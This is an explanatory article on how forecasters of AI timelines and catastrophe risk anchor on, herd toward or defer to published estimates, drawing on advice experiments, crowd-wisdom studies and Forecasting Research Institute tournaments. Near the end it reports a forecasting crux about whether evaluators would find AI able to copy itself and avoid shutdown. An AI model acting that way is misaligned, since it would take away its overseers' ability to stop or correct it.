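# How far forecasts follow published expert estimates and shared community opinion

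## What anchoring, herding and deference mean in forecasting

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually take the form of a probability (a 5% chance of catastrophe this century) or a date (human-level AI by 2040). Most people who give such a number have already seen someone else's in a survey, on a forecasting website or in a blog post, and several fields have studied how this affects their own forecasts. Psychologists use the term anchoring, economists herding, and philosophers deference. Deference is also the term used in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good and whose members have produced many of the published estimates of AI risk.

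Suppose that four people each put the risk of some catastrophe at 5%. All four may have spent months on the question, with different data and models, and reached 5% separately. Or one of them may have done this work and the other three repeated her answer. A reader who sees only the four numbers cannot tell which happened, but the separate estimates deserve more trust. Averaging four guesses with unrelated errors roughly halves the error to expect from one guess, while averaging a guess with three copies of itself does not reduce the error at all. If the first person then finds a mistake in her spreadsheet and drops to 1%, the three who copied her have no reason left for saying 5%, whereas three people who worked separately have lost very little of theirs.

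Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people treat one another's AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability) as separate conclusions when most of them trace back to a few individuals, with ten given as an example. Clarke attached a survey to the post to help find out whom people follow.

### Probability, odds and median

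When a forecaster with good judgement gives many events a probability of 5%, about one in twenty of them should happen. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it doesn't, so 5% is 1 to 19, 50% is 1 to 1 and 90% is 9 to 1. Odds are useful because equal changes in percentage points can reflect very unequal changes in belief. For example, a move from 50% to 55% raises the odds by about a fifth, while a move from 5% to 10% more than doubles them.

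The median of a set of answers is the middle one. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts and are scored for accuracy, shows its users a *community prediction*, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus' *FAQ* gives an example in which three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. If the lowest forecast fell from 20% to 1%, the median would stay at 60%. But if the middle forecaster withdrew, it would drop to 50%, halfway between the remaining two forecasts, even though neither had changed. An *expert survey median* is the middle answer among the experts who replied. "Median" can also describe one person's forecast of a date: someone who says "median 2040" thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then.

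### The terms

An *anchor* is a number that a person sees before making an estimate, and *anchoring* means keeping the estimate closer to that number than the information in it justifies. The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

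Anchoring also affects estimates of risks that people have thought about before. Plous's *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes surveys of more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987 on the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Respondents who first considered whether the chance was above or below 1% gave lower estimates than people who saw no figure, and those who first considered 90% or 99% gave higher ones. This evidence is a little less clear-cut than the wheel experiment, since respondents could reasonably have taken the figure as a hint from someone who had studied the matter.

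*Herding* means reporting a number closer to the consensus than one's own information supports, often because of incentives. A forecaster who herds may privately believe a different number, unlike an anchored person, who believes the number she gives. *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (Trueman, 1994) describes stock analysts who release forecasts similar to those other analysts have already announced, even when their own information does not justify it.

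Forecasters can have a reason to shade their forecasts toward the consensus even when clients reward accuracy. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) describes the mechanism, which a made-up example can illustrate. The public consensus for economic growth is 2%, and an economist's private research points to 4%. The two deserve equal weight, so her honest forecast is 3%. Her clients know the consensus, so if they assume she is honest, they can work back from 3% to the 4% in her research. They will then judge her research by how close 4% comes to the outcome. But she expects the outcome to be 3%, so she expects her research to look one point too high. She would seem better informed if her clients thought the research had pointed to 3%, and to give them that impression she has to announce 2.5%.

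Clients can recognize this. In Marinovic and colleagues' equilibrium, the forecaster can credibly convey the direction of her private information but not its strength. Contests have the opposite effect. When only the most accurate forecaster wins attention, forecasters benefit from exaggerating, because a winner with an unusual forecast shares the prize with fewer people. In their model, forecasters report honestly only when the two pressures happen to cancel out.

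*Deference* means adopting another person's estimate, wholly or partly, because of who that person is, without having checked their reasons. One of Clarke's sample statements comes from a person who adopts the timelines of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who seems to have thought about the question most. Another comes from a person who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model, got a median of 2030 and does not yet know whether they accept the model's assumptions. The second person defers to Cotra on the model's structure but chooses the inputs themselves. Someone who examines an argument and finds it convincing is not deferring. But a commenter under Clarke's post observed that people who hear a date together with technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded them, when they actually trusted the speaker.

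Some writers recommend keeping two numbers to track such borrowing. An *independent impression* is what a person would believe from the arguments and data they have examined, leaving out what others believe. An *all-things-considered view* is what they believe after taking others' beliefs into account. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives the example of Adam and Beatrice, who are equally able and equally well informed but disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam puts the probability at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. Lewis argues that both should settle on 60% once they know of the disagreement. Adam would then have an independent impression of 80% and an all-things-considered view of 60%.

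Lewis thinks that the independent impression is usually the more helpful one to state in public. Reporting a figure already adjusted toward other people's opinions can lead to double counting. Suppose Adam's impression is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%, but Adam averages the two and reports 60%. A newcomer who averages Adam's 60% with Beatrice's 40% gets 50%, ten points below the midpoint of their impressions. Beatrice's impression gets three quarters of the weight because it is counted once under her own name and again as half of Adam's figure. In a *deference cascade*, people defer to others who were themselves deferring, and the double counting compounds along the chain. *Dangers of deference* describes groups that count one piece of evidence two, three or four times in this way.

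The distinction predates the worry about AI timelines. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* traces it to 2008, when a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion people held before they factored in everybody else's. The economist Robin Hanson soon questioned where to draw the line. He asked whether a fact is part of his impression or his belief if he has just looked it up in an encyclopedia and another person vaguely remembers doing so long ago. Almost everything anyone knows about AI comes at least partly from other people, so an impression can be more or less independent.

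### When moving toward another person's number is reasonable

If a man believes the bins go out on Thursday but finds on Tuesday morning that all his neighbours have put theirs out, he should doubt his memory. Lewis gives this example and a stronger one about expertise, in which a person who has read an atomic clock learns practically nothing more about the time from a sundial. *Tools for deferring gracefully* also gives a practical reason to defer, which is that nobody has time to become an expert on more than a few of the questions on which they must take a view.

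How far to move is harder to say. Lewis argues that equals should move to the midpoint, because each person's figure already reflects everything they know, and giving extra weight to their own reasons would count those reasons twice. A commenter under Clarke's post preferred that people with no earlier evidence on a claim multiply their own odds by the other person's. Adam's 4 to 1 and Beatrice's 2 to 3 would make 8 to 3, or about 73%. The two rules can give different answers even when people agree. If Adam and Beatrice both said 80%, the midpoint would be 80%, while multiplication would give 16 to 1, or 94%.

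Which is right depends on where the two opinions came from. If Adam and Beatrice started from even odds, and he examined the leaves while she examined the bark, each has evidence that the other lacks. Both should then rise from 80% to about 94%, provided the two clues are related only through whether the tree is an oak. If they read the same page of the same field guide, they should stay at 80%.

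Psychologists measure such shifts by the *weight on advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward a number they are shown, as a share of the distance between the two. A forecaster who starts at 20%, sees 10% and ends at 15% has given the advice a weight of one half. Because that weight could be too high, too low or right, movement alone doesn't prove bias. A test for anchoring or herding has to show that forecasters moved more than the information in the number warrants.

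The wheel of fortune experiment meets this test easily, because a random number warrants no movement. An expert median warrants some, so the experimenter needs another benchmark. Outcomes can provide one where they arrive regularly. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann explain such a method for forecasts of housing starts. Forecasters who publish their honest medians should be too high about half the time, whatever the consensus was. If they shade their numbers toward the consensus, the outcome will exceed their forecast more than half the time when they forecast above the consensus, and less than half the time when they forecast below it. Nobody can yet run this check on forecasts of AI catastrophe this century, so a charge of herding in that field is difficult to prove or rebut.

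### Four routes to agreement

When a company announces strong earnings, many analysts may raise their estimates within days. In Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011), the finance professor Narasimhan Jegadeesh distinguishes this kind of agreement from the kind that comes from incentives to imitate. The analysts have done nothing wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had investigated separately, because an error in the company's accounts would mislead all of them.

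**Copying** covers both deliberate deference and anchoring that the forecaster does not notice. It can make individual forecasts more accurate but the group's consensus less accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* found this pattern on a forecasting site, using data on 1,317 quarterly earnings announcements by 471 firms between 2012 and 2014. When users looked at earlier forecasts before entering their own, the consensus became less accurate, apparently because they discarded useful information that only they had. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not bias later ones.

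**Incentives to agree.** The economist who announces 2.5% has an incentive to agree with others, as do the weaker analysts Jegadeesh mentions, who imitate better ones in the hope of higher pay. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (2022) extends the theory from single numbers to probability distributions. In its model, experts report central estimates that are too close together and overstate their uncertainty, so a wide range doesn't guarantee that a forecaster is reporting what she thinks.

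**Selection** can produce agreement among the people surveyed even if nobody copied anyone else or had a reason to please. Suppose a hundred students look into AI risk separately and reach estimates scattered between almost zero and 50%. If the twenty most worried took jobs in AI safety and the rest did something else, a survey of AI safety staff would find broad agreement on a high number. Selection also affects which opinions people hear and count. One commenter under Clarke's post asked how a listener had come to be talking to a particular forecaster. Another warned of "anti-deference", in which a community dismisses a critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, or even becomes more confident because he disagrees.

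### The published numbers that forecasters have often seen

A handful of published estimates recur in discussions of AI timelines and AI risk. In its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the research group AI Impacts asks researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences when they expect certain milestones and how likely they think a disastrous outcome is. Metaculus runs long-standing questions on when general AI will arrive, and anyone can look up the community prediction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the probability of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years, with separate figures for AI and other causes. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, divided the case for AI catastrophe into a series of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigned a probability to each and multiplied them together.

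In her timelines report, circulated as a draft in 2020, Cotra estimates when developers could afford the computation to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. She took her reference points for the amount of computation from biology, including the human brain and the whole course of evolution. Readers call the report "bio anchors", where "anchor" means a starting point for a calculation, not the psychological bias. Cotra and Carlsmith were colleagues at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, when they wrote their reports.

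## How far people move toward a number they are shown

Even a random number can shift people's answers substantially. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, median answers differed by 20 points between groups shown numbers 55 points apart. That is about 36% of the gap, although the numbers were random and should have had no effect. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) summarizes later research as showing that people adjust too little from a number even when they know it is arbitrary. *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring* (Olson, Twardy and colleagues, 2014) describes this tendency as extremely difficult to correct.

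Psychologists study how people respond to informative numbers, such as an expert's estimate, in experiments on advice. In these experiments, ignoring the number can be as much of a mistake as copying it.

### Measuring the movement

In the usual experiment, a participant estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise. The experimenter calculates

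weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of an event at 20%, sees an expert's estimate of 5% and revises hers to 15%. She has moved 5 of the 15 percentage points between her first estimate and the expert's, so the weight is 0.33.

Her weight is smaller if we measure the same move in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Statisticians often use this scale because equal distances on it multiply the odds by equal amounts. Her 20% is odds of 1 to 4, her 15% is about 1 to 5.7, and the expert's 5% is 1 to 19. The log-odds are about −1.39, −1.73 and −2.94, so she has moved 0.35 of the 1.56 between her 20% and the expert's 5%, a weight of 0.22.

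The choice of scale matters more when the probabilities are very small. If the expert had said 0.1% and the forecaster had gone from 20% to 10%, the weight she gave the expert's estimate would be 0.50 in percentage points and 0.15 in log-odds. Depending on the scale, a writer could fairly report that she moved halfway to the expert's estimate or only slightly toward it.

The formula can also give extreme weights when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 20%, sees 19% and ends at 17% gets a weight of 3. Researchers handle such cases differently, and their choices affect the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts over 32 rounds with advice from a human expert or from AI systems. The human expert's average weight was 0.44 when the researchers dropped rounds with small gaps between the first estimate and the advice,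 and forced every remaining weight to lie between 0 and 1. Fitting one weight to all the rounds together gave 0.55.

### The average weight

In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that the average weight given to advice was 0.39. They cite an earlier figure of around 0.30 from a 2009 paper by Soll and Larrick. Both are below 0.50, which would usually be the best weight if the adviser were equally well informed and had worked independently. Bailey and colleagues also found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, which would mean the true average is below 0.39.

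Psychologists call this shortfall *egocentric discounting*, and Bailey and colleagues trace the idea to a 2000 paper by Yaniv and Kleinberger. One proposed explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but usually not for the adviser's.

The average weight of 0.39 is close to the 36% shift in the wheel experiment, though the comparison is loose because the first figure comes from individuals' revisions and the second from the medians of two groups. A shift of about this size is much too large when the number is random, but too small when it is an equal's estimate.

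The best weight for a crowd's average can be much higher than one half. A person who sees the average of nine other people's estimates, all independent and as good as hers, should move 90% of the way toward it, because hers is only one of ten estimates. Bailey and colleagues found no sign that people gave several advisers more weight than one, although fewer than 6% of the results they pooled came from studies with several advisers. If that finding holds up, people under-use an independent crowd even more than they under-use a single adviser.

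An average weight can also misrepresent what a typical person does. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three advice experiments, one of them on forecasting, and found that the weights in each fell into three clusters. Some people keep their first answer, some take the adviser's and others settle somewhere between. If 39 people out of 100 copied the expert and 61 ignored him, the average weight would be 0.39 even though nobody compromised. That group would still give someone counting independent opinions 61 estimates that the expert had not changed, while a group in which all 100 people moved 39% of the way would give none.

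### What raises the weight

How far people move depends most on the adviser's reputation. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 48% of the way toward advisers whose description suggested high-quality advice, such as experts, 37% toward advisers described neutrally and 32% toward those described as poor. The last two figures are so close that they may not differ. Bailey and colleagues cite Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation that people treat mediocre and bad advisers much alike because they fear bad advice from a mediocre adviser more than they value the chance of good advice.

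Bailey and colleagues conclude that only the perceived quality of advice had an effect of its own on how much weight people gave it. But they could determine the advice's actual accuracy for just 35% of their results, and they left accuracy out of the analysis that compared the main factors. The evidence that people respond to reputation is therefore much better than the evidence that they don't respond to accuracy.

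People also give advice more weight when the question is uncertain. When participants knew nothing useful about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings of a service or forecasts of a stock. In three of the experiments, which asked about coffee sales, participants moved between 51% and 68% of the way. Forecasts of AI risk seem to belong in this uncertain group, though the group mixes questions that are partly a matter of taste, such as the quality of a hotel, with forecasts that will turn out right or wrong, such as those of coffee sales.

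How far people move also depends on the gap between their own estimate and the one they are shown. In one of the experiments that Himmelstein reanalysed, people estimated distances between European capitals and gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own answer or very far from it. A forecaster whose own estimate is 50% might therefore give more weight to one colleague's 30% than to another's 0.1%, even if both had equally good reasons.

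### What happens to a group when its members move

Advice can make each person more accurate without making the group's average more accurate. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140, for an average of 110. After seeing each other's guesses, both move halfway to the average, to 95 and 125. Their errors shrink from 20 and 40 to 5 and 25, but the average is still 110.

This follows from an identity known as the *diversity prediction theorem*:

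squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their answers

In the example, the members' average squared error falls from 1,000 to 325 and the variance from 900 to 225. The difference between the two, which is the squared error of the average, stays at 100. An observer who sees only the final answers might take their closer agreement as a sign that the average has become more reliable, which it hasn't. If the pair moved closer still, to 105 and 115, their range would no longer include the truth.

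Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, looked for this pattern in 144 students in Zurich. In twelve sessions of twelve, the students sat alone in cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw no information about the others' answers on two of the questions, the average of all twelve answers on another two, and everyone's individual answers on the other two. They earned money for any answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers, and nothing for agreeing with one another.

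When students could see the others' answers, the spread of answers shrank substantially, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting how many of the twelve answers lay on each side of the truth and taking the smaller count, so a perfectly centred group scored six. Groups that saw others' answers scored about one point lower than groups that did not. Students who saw others' answers also became more confident.

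Lorenz and colleagues regard this extra confidence as misleading, since the groups had not become more accurate. But by their own theorem, if the spread of answers falls and the group's error does not rise, the members must on average have become more accurate. A student may therefore have been right to feel surer of her final answer, though it would be a mistake to treat twelve such answers as twelve separate confirmations.

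The average shown to the students was also a poor guide. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, and most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average of the first answers up to 2,644. Over all six questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than a student's own first answer only 21% of the time. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of huge guesses and was 132 for the question about Switzerland. They acknowledge that the groups' error fell slightly when students saw the average, which they attribute to a too-high average raising answers that were too low. Another set of questions could have produced a different result.

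Other researchers soon disputed the general conclusion. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites research on the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of each round before the next. In a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl, answers became more accurate with feedback, whether statistics or arguments, than without it.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) gave the best-known reply in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They put people in networks of 40 and asked them, for instance, how many candies a jar held or what share of a crowd wore hats. Participants answered once alone and then revised their answer twice. They had a minute for each answer and earned more for greater accuracy. In the decentralized networks, each person saw the average answer of four neighbours. In the centralized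 networks, one person was connected to the other 39, who were connected only to that person.

Across 13 trials of Becker and colleagues' decentralized groups, the error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers, and it fell in 12 of the 13. If everyone had moved the same share of the way toward their neighbours, the shifts would have cancelled out and left the mean unchanged, because each person had the same number of neighbours. The most likely explanation is that people with worse first answers moved further. The centralized groups improved when the central person's influence pulled the average toward the truth and got worse when it pulled the average away.

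The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. In Zurich the students who saw an average all saw the same one, with no central participant, and their groups' error fell slightly. Becker and colleagues found a modest improvement that was consistent enough to be statistically significant. Their data also show the same growth in misleading agreement. The error of the mean fell by about 11%, but the spread of answers within a group fell by 43%, from 0.96 to 0.55. Going by these averages, the truth was about 0.7 of the group's standard deviations from its mean at the start and about 1.1 at the end. Someone who judged the group's reliability by how closely its members agreed would have been further off at the end, even though the mean had improved.

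*Effects of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (2012) uses a simple mathematical model to argue that whether influence helps a crowd depends on how varied and how accurate its first estimates are. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experimental datasets covering 2,885 people. They concluded that the shape of the network matters only in combination with the distribution of first estimates. A dominant figure could help a crowd that starts out badly wrong and harm one that starts out nearly right. Nobody knows yet which kind of crowd is forecasting AI timelines.

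### Forecasters who see a market price

Most people who see a published forecast have not written down their own estimate beforehand. The forecast might therefore influence them more than advice influences people in experiments, who have already committed to an estimate. The weight on advice can't measure this difference because its formula requires a first estimate. Researchers have to compare the estimates of people who saw the number first with those of people who did not.

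Olson and colleagues ran such a comparison on DAGGRE, an online prediction market about world events. Users could see the market's current probability for an event and change it. The researchers randomly assigned half of about 2,550 registrants to give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate before they could see the market. They expected this to keep people from anchoring on the market's probability and to make their later changes to it more accurate.

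Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the market price had little detectable effect. These people moved significantly closer to the price once they saw it, and their first changes to it did not differ significantly from those of users who had seen it from the start. They were somewhat more accurate on average, with a Brier score of 0.60 against 0.71, but this difference could have been chance. The Brier score is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Olson and colleagues concluded that the market price influenced people without making them less accurate.

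The similarity between the two groups' price changes is weaker evidence against anchoring than it sounds. Of the 412 people who gave an estimate first on a question that later resolved, only 80 went on to change a market price, and they may have been unusually keen or confident. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a moderate anchoring effect. The test also works only if writing down an estimate protects people from being influenced by a price they see afterward. If both groups gave the price too much weight when they changed it, their changes would still look alike.

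Forecasting sites can still gain from asking for an estimate before showing the price, even if this does not change what people say later. DAGGRE recorded what its users thought before they saw the price, so an analyst can average those first estimates separately. This would be impossible if users had seen the price from the start.

### Forecasters who see a machine's prediction

Abeliuk and colleagues measured a much smaller shift than the advice experiments did. They studied SAGE, a website where volunteers forecast political and economic events over about seven months. One question was about the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar on 29 June 2018. All users saw a chart of past values. A randomly chosen group also saw a forecast, with a shaded band for its uncertainty, from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series forward from its past values.

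Nobody had to state a belief before seeing the machine's forecast. Abeliuk and colleagues instead used the group without it to estimate what the others would have said. They treated each forecast as a mixture,

forecast = α × prior belief + (1 − α) × machine forecast

and found the α that fitted best. If users without the machine averaged 60%, the machine said 30% and users who saw it averaged 55.8%, then α would be 0.86. That was in fact the average over the tournament, so people gave the machine a weight of about 0.14. The forecasts of those who saw the machine also varied less, with an average variance of 0.052 instead of 0.073. This is roughly the reduction to expect if everyone moves 14% of the way toward the same number.

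In the main regression, the more accurate half of forecasters gave the machine a baseline weight of about 0.15, and the less accurate half gave it about 0.07. Both halves gave it about 0.06 more when it was more extreme in the direction that people already favoured. They also trusted it more when it had a good record and when it was in fact outperforming the humans, and the more accurate half responded much more strongly to whether it was outperforming them. The paper is inconsistent about difficulty. Its regression shows slightly less trust in the machine on harder questions, but its discussion describes forecasters as taking advice when a task is difficult.

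People may have had good reason to give the machine's forecasts a weight of only 0.14. ARIMA used only past values, which everyone could see in the chart, so its forecasts often added little, and some were worse than the humans'. When Abeliuk and colleagues simulated what would happen if people trusted the machine more, the losses on questions where it did badly were larger than the gains where it did well. They also note that their method can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own view.

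### Why these results differ from the laboratory's

Differences in procedure probably explain part of the gap between 0.39 and 0.14. In an advice experiment, the researcher shows someone a number and immediately asks whether they want to change their answer, which more or less invites them to change it. SAGE's users saw the forecast as a line on a chart, which they could overlook. Abeliuk and colleagues also averaged over everyone who had access to the forecast, including any who ignored it.

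Forecasters on a website also know more than experimental subjects do. They can spend an hour reading about Korean monetary policy, while someone guessing the number of candies in a jar has a photograph and one minute. People who have more information themselves should give other people's numbers less weight. Volunteers who keep returning to a forecasting site are also likely to be more interested in the questions, and more practised at answering them, than most experimental subjects.

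A preference for human advisers may also have contributed. Abeliuk and colleagues cite experiments in which people moved less toward a forecast attributed to a statistical method than toward the same forecast attributed to a human expert. This preference may not extend to newer systems. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the fitted weight was 0.55 for both the human expert and a personal AI.

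The DAGGRE study differs mainly in what it counts as anchoring. Olson and colleagues looked for a loss of accuracy, not just movement toward the market price, which will often make a forecast better. Harm from anchoring would show up mainly on questions where the market was badly wrong, and finding enough of those takes many questions with known outcomes.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe lack two things that may have kept the weight low on SAGE: a long series of past values to check a number against, and regular feedback on whose numbers deserve trust. Many of the published estimates also come from people known for studying the subject. The laboratory weights of 0.48 for well-regarded advisers and 0.55 for uncertain quantities may therefore be a better guide to how far people move in this field than the 0.14 from SAGE, although those experiments asked about much more ordinary things.

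## What experts and superforecasters did when they saw each other's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which people argued about AI risk for weeks or months and could see the other side's forecasts and reasoning. They changed their forecasts far less than participants in advice experiments, who on average move 39% of the way toward the advice. In most of those experiments, participants spend a minute or two on an unfamiliar question and learn almost nothing about the adviser's reasons.

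### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record on short-run questions. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or threats to humanity in general.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the combined team debated the questions and forecast again. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and discussions and could revise their own forecasts once more.

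The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts on questions that would soon have answers, and for written arguments that persuaded others. On long-run questions, it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because it could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction.

The groups' final forecasts were far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster 1%. They differed most on AI. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, reports median forecasts of 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters for extinction caused by AI, a roughly eightfold difference. "Extinction" here included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

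Four months of discussion did little to close these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much.

### Movement within each group

Superforecasters moved closer to one another. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports how the spread of people's central estimates changed on two questions. One asked when a single AI system would pass a set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to tell it from a human. The other asked how likely Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, was to affirm by a given year that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match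 people at most intellectual work.

| Question | Group | Number answering | Change in standard deviation | Final median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | Superforecasters | 32–34 | −38% | 2060 |
| Date of advanced AI | AI experts | 9 | +35% | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Superforecasters | 27–32 | −42% | 20.5% by 2050 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | AI experts | 5 | +207% | 46% by 2050 |

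The superforecasters' spread could have narrowed because they moved toward the middle of their own group or because they moved toward the experts' 2046. If each had gone 38% of the way toward either point, the standard deviation would have fallen by 38%. Moving toward their own middle would have left their median unchanged, but if they had moved toward the experts, their median would have had to start at about 2069 to finish at 2060. A nine-year shift is hard to reconcile with the finding that few minds changed, so most of the movement was probably toward their own group. They had also spent a whole stage talking only to other superforecasters.

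The movement may still have been reasonable, since a superforecaster might have pointed out a relevant study that the others had missed. But the forecasts from the first stage are a better source of independent opinions.

The larger spread among experts is much weaker evidence, because so few of them answered. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. If the lowest drops to 1% and the other four stay the same, the standard deviation triples. Hadshar reports a tripling for the Bostrom question, so the wider spread there could come from one or two experts whom the superforecasters had persuaded. It could also come from experts dropping out, which can change a group's spread without anyone revising a forecast. A commenter under the institute's announcement puts the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

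The two groups' forecasts moved closer together on at least one question. Experts' initial forecasts for the computing behind AI in 2030 were much higher than superforecasters'. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts, and the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Participants in the XPT had divided their attention among 59 questions. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people and one main question, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would not recover. The format was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

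The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 people in the concerned group were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had suggested them. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

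The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. If we treat each median as one person's forecast, the sceptics gave the other side's forecast a weight of about 0.001 and the concerned group gave it 0.20, measured in percentage points. In log-odds, which suit probabilities this small better, the weights were about 0.03 and 0.05. Two people who regarded each other as equals and split the difference would have met at about 12.5% in percentage points, or at 1.8% in log-odds.

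Even these weights probably overstate how far the groups persuaded each other. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Those three would presumably have lowered their forecasts without meeting the sceptics.

The collaboration was more successful at finding where the two sides disagreed. Both expected powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. The two sides gave fairly similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned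 group, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

The groups also had different worldviews. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would remain difficult. Concerned participants thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent species to be just as dangerous to us. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

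The institute then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics and a negative one would reassure the concerned group, but the participants' own answers implied that learning the result would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

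Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, though it hasn't ruled out a wish to conform. Either way, the answers suggest that people would respond to their peers even though they barely responded to their opponents.

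### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which included 339 experts and 60 superforecasters. The two groups mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress.

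Experts and superforecasters were still close in the survey of April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts of whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition required a commercial system that could beat a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave a median probability of 80%. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

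The difference between this three-year gap and the 14 years between the XPT's 2046 and 2060 doesn't show that the groups converged, because the XPT question set a lower bar for the AI and went to different people. The panel's first survey in 2025 also has no counterpart to the 2050 and 2047 medians.

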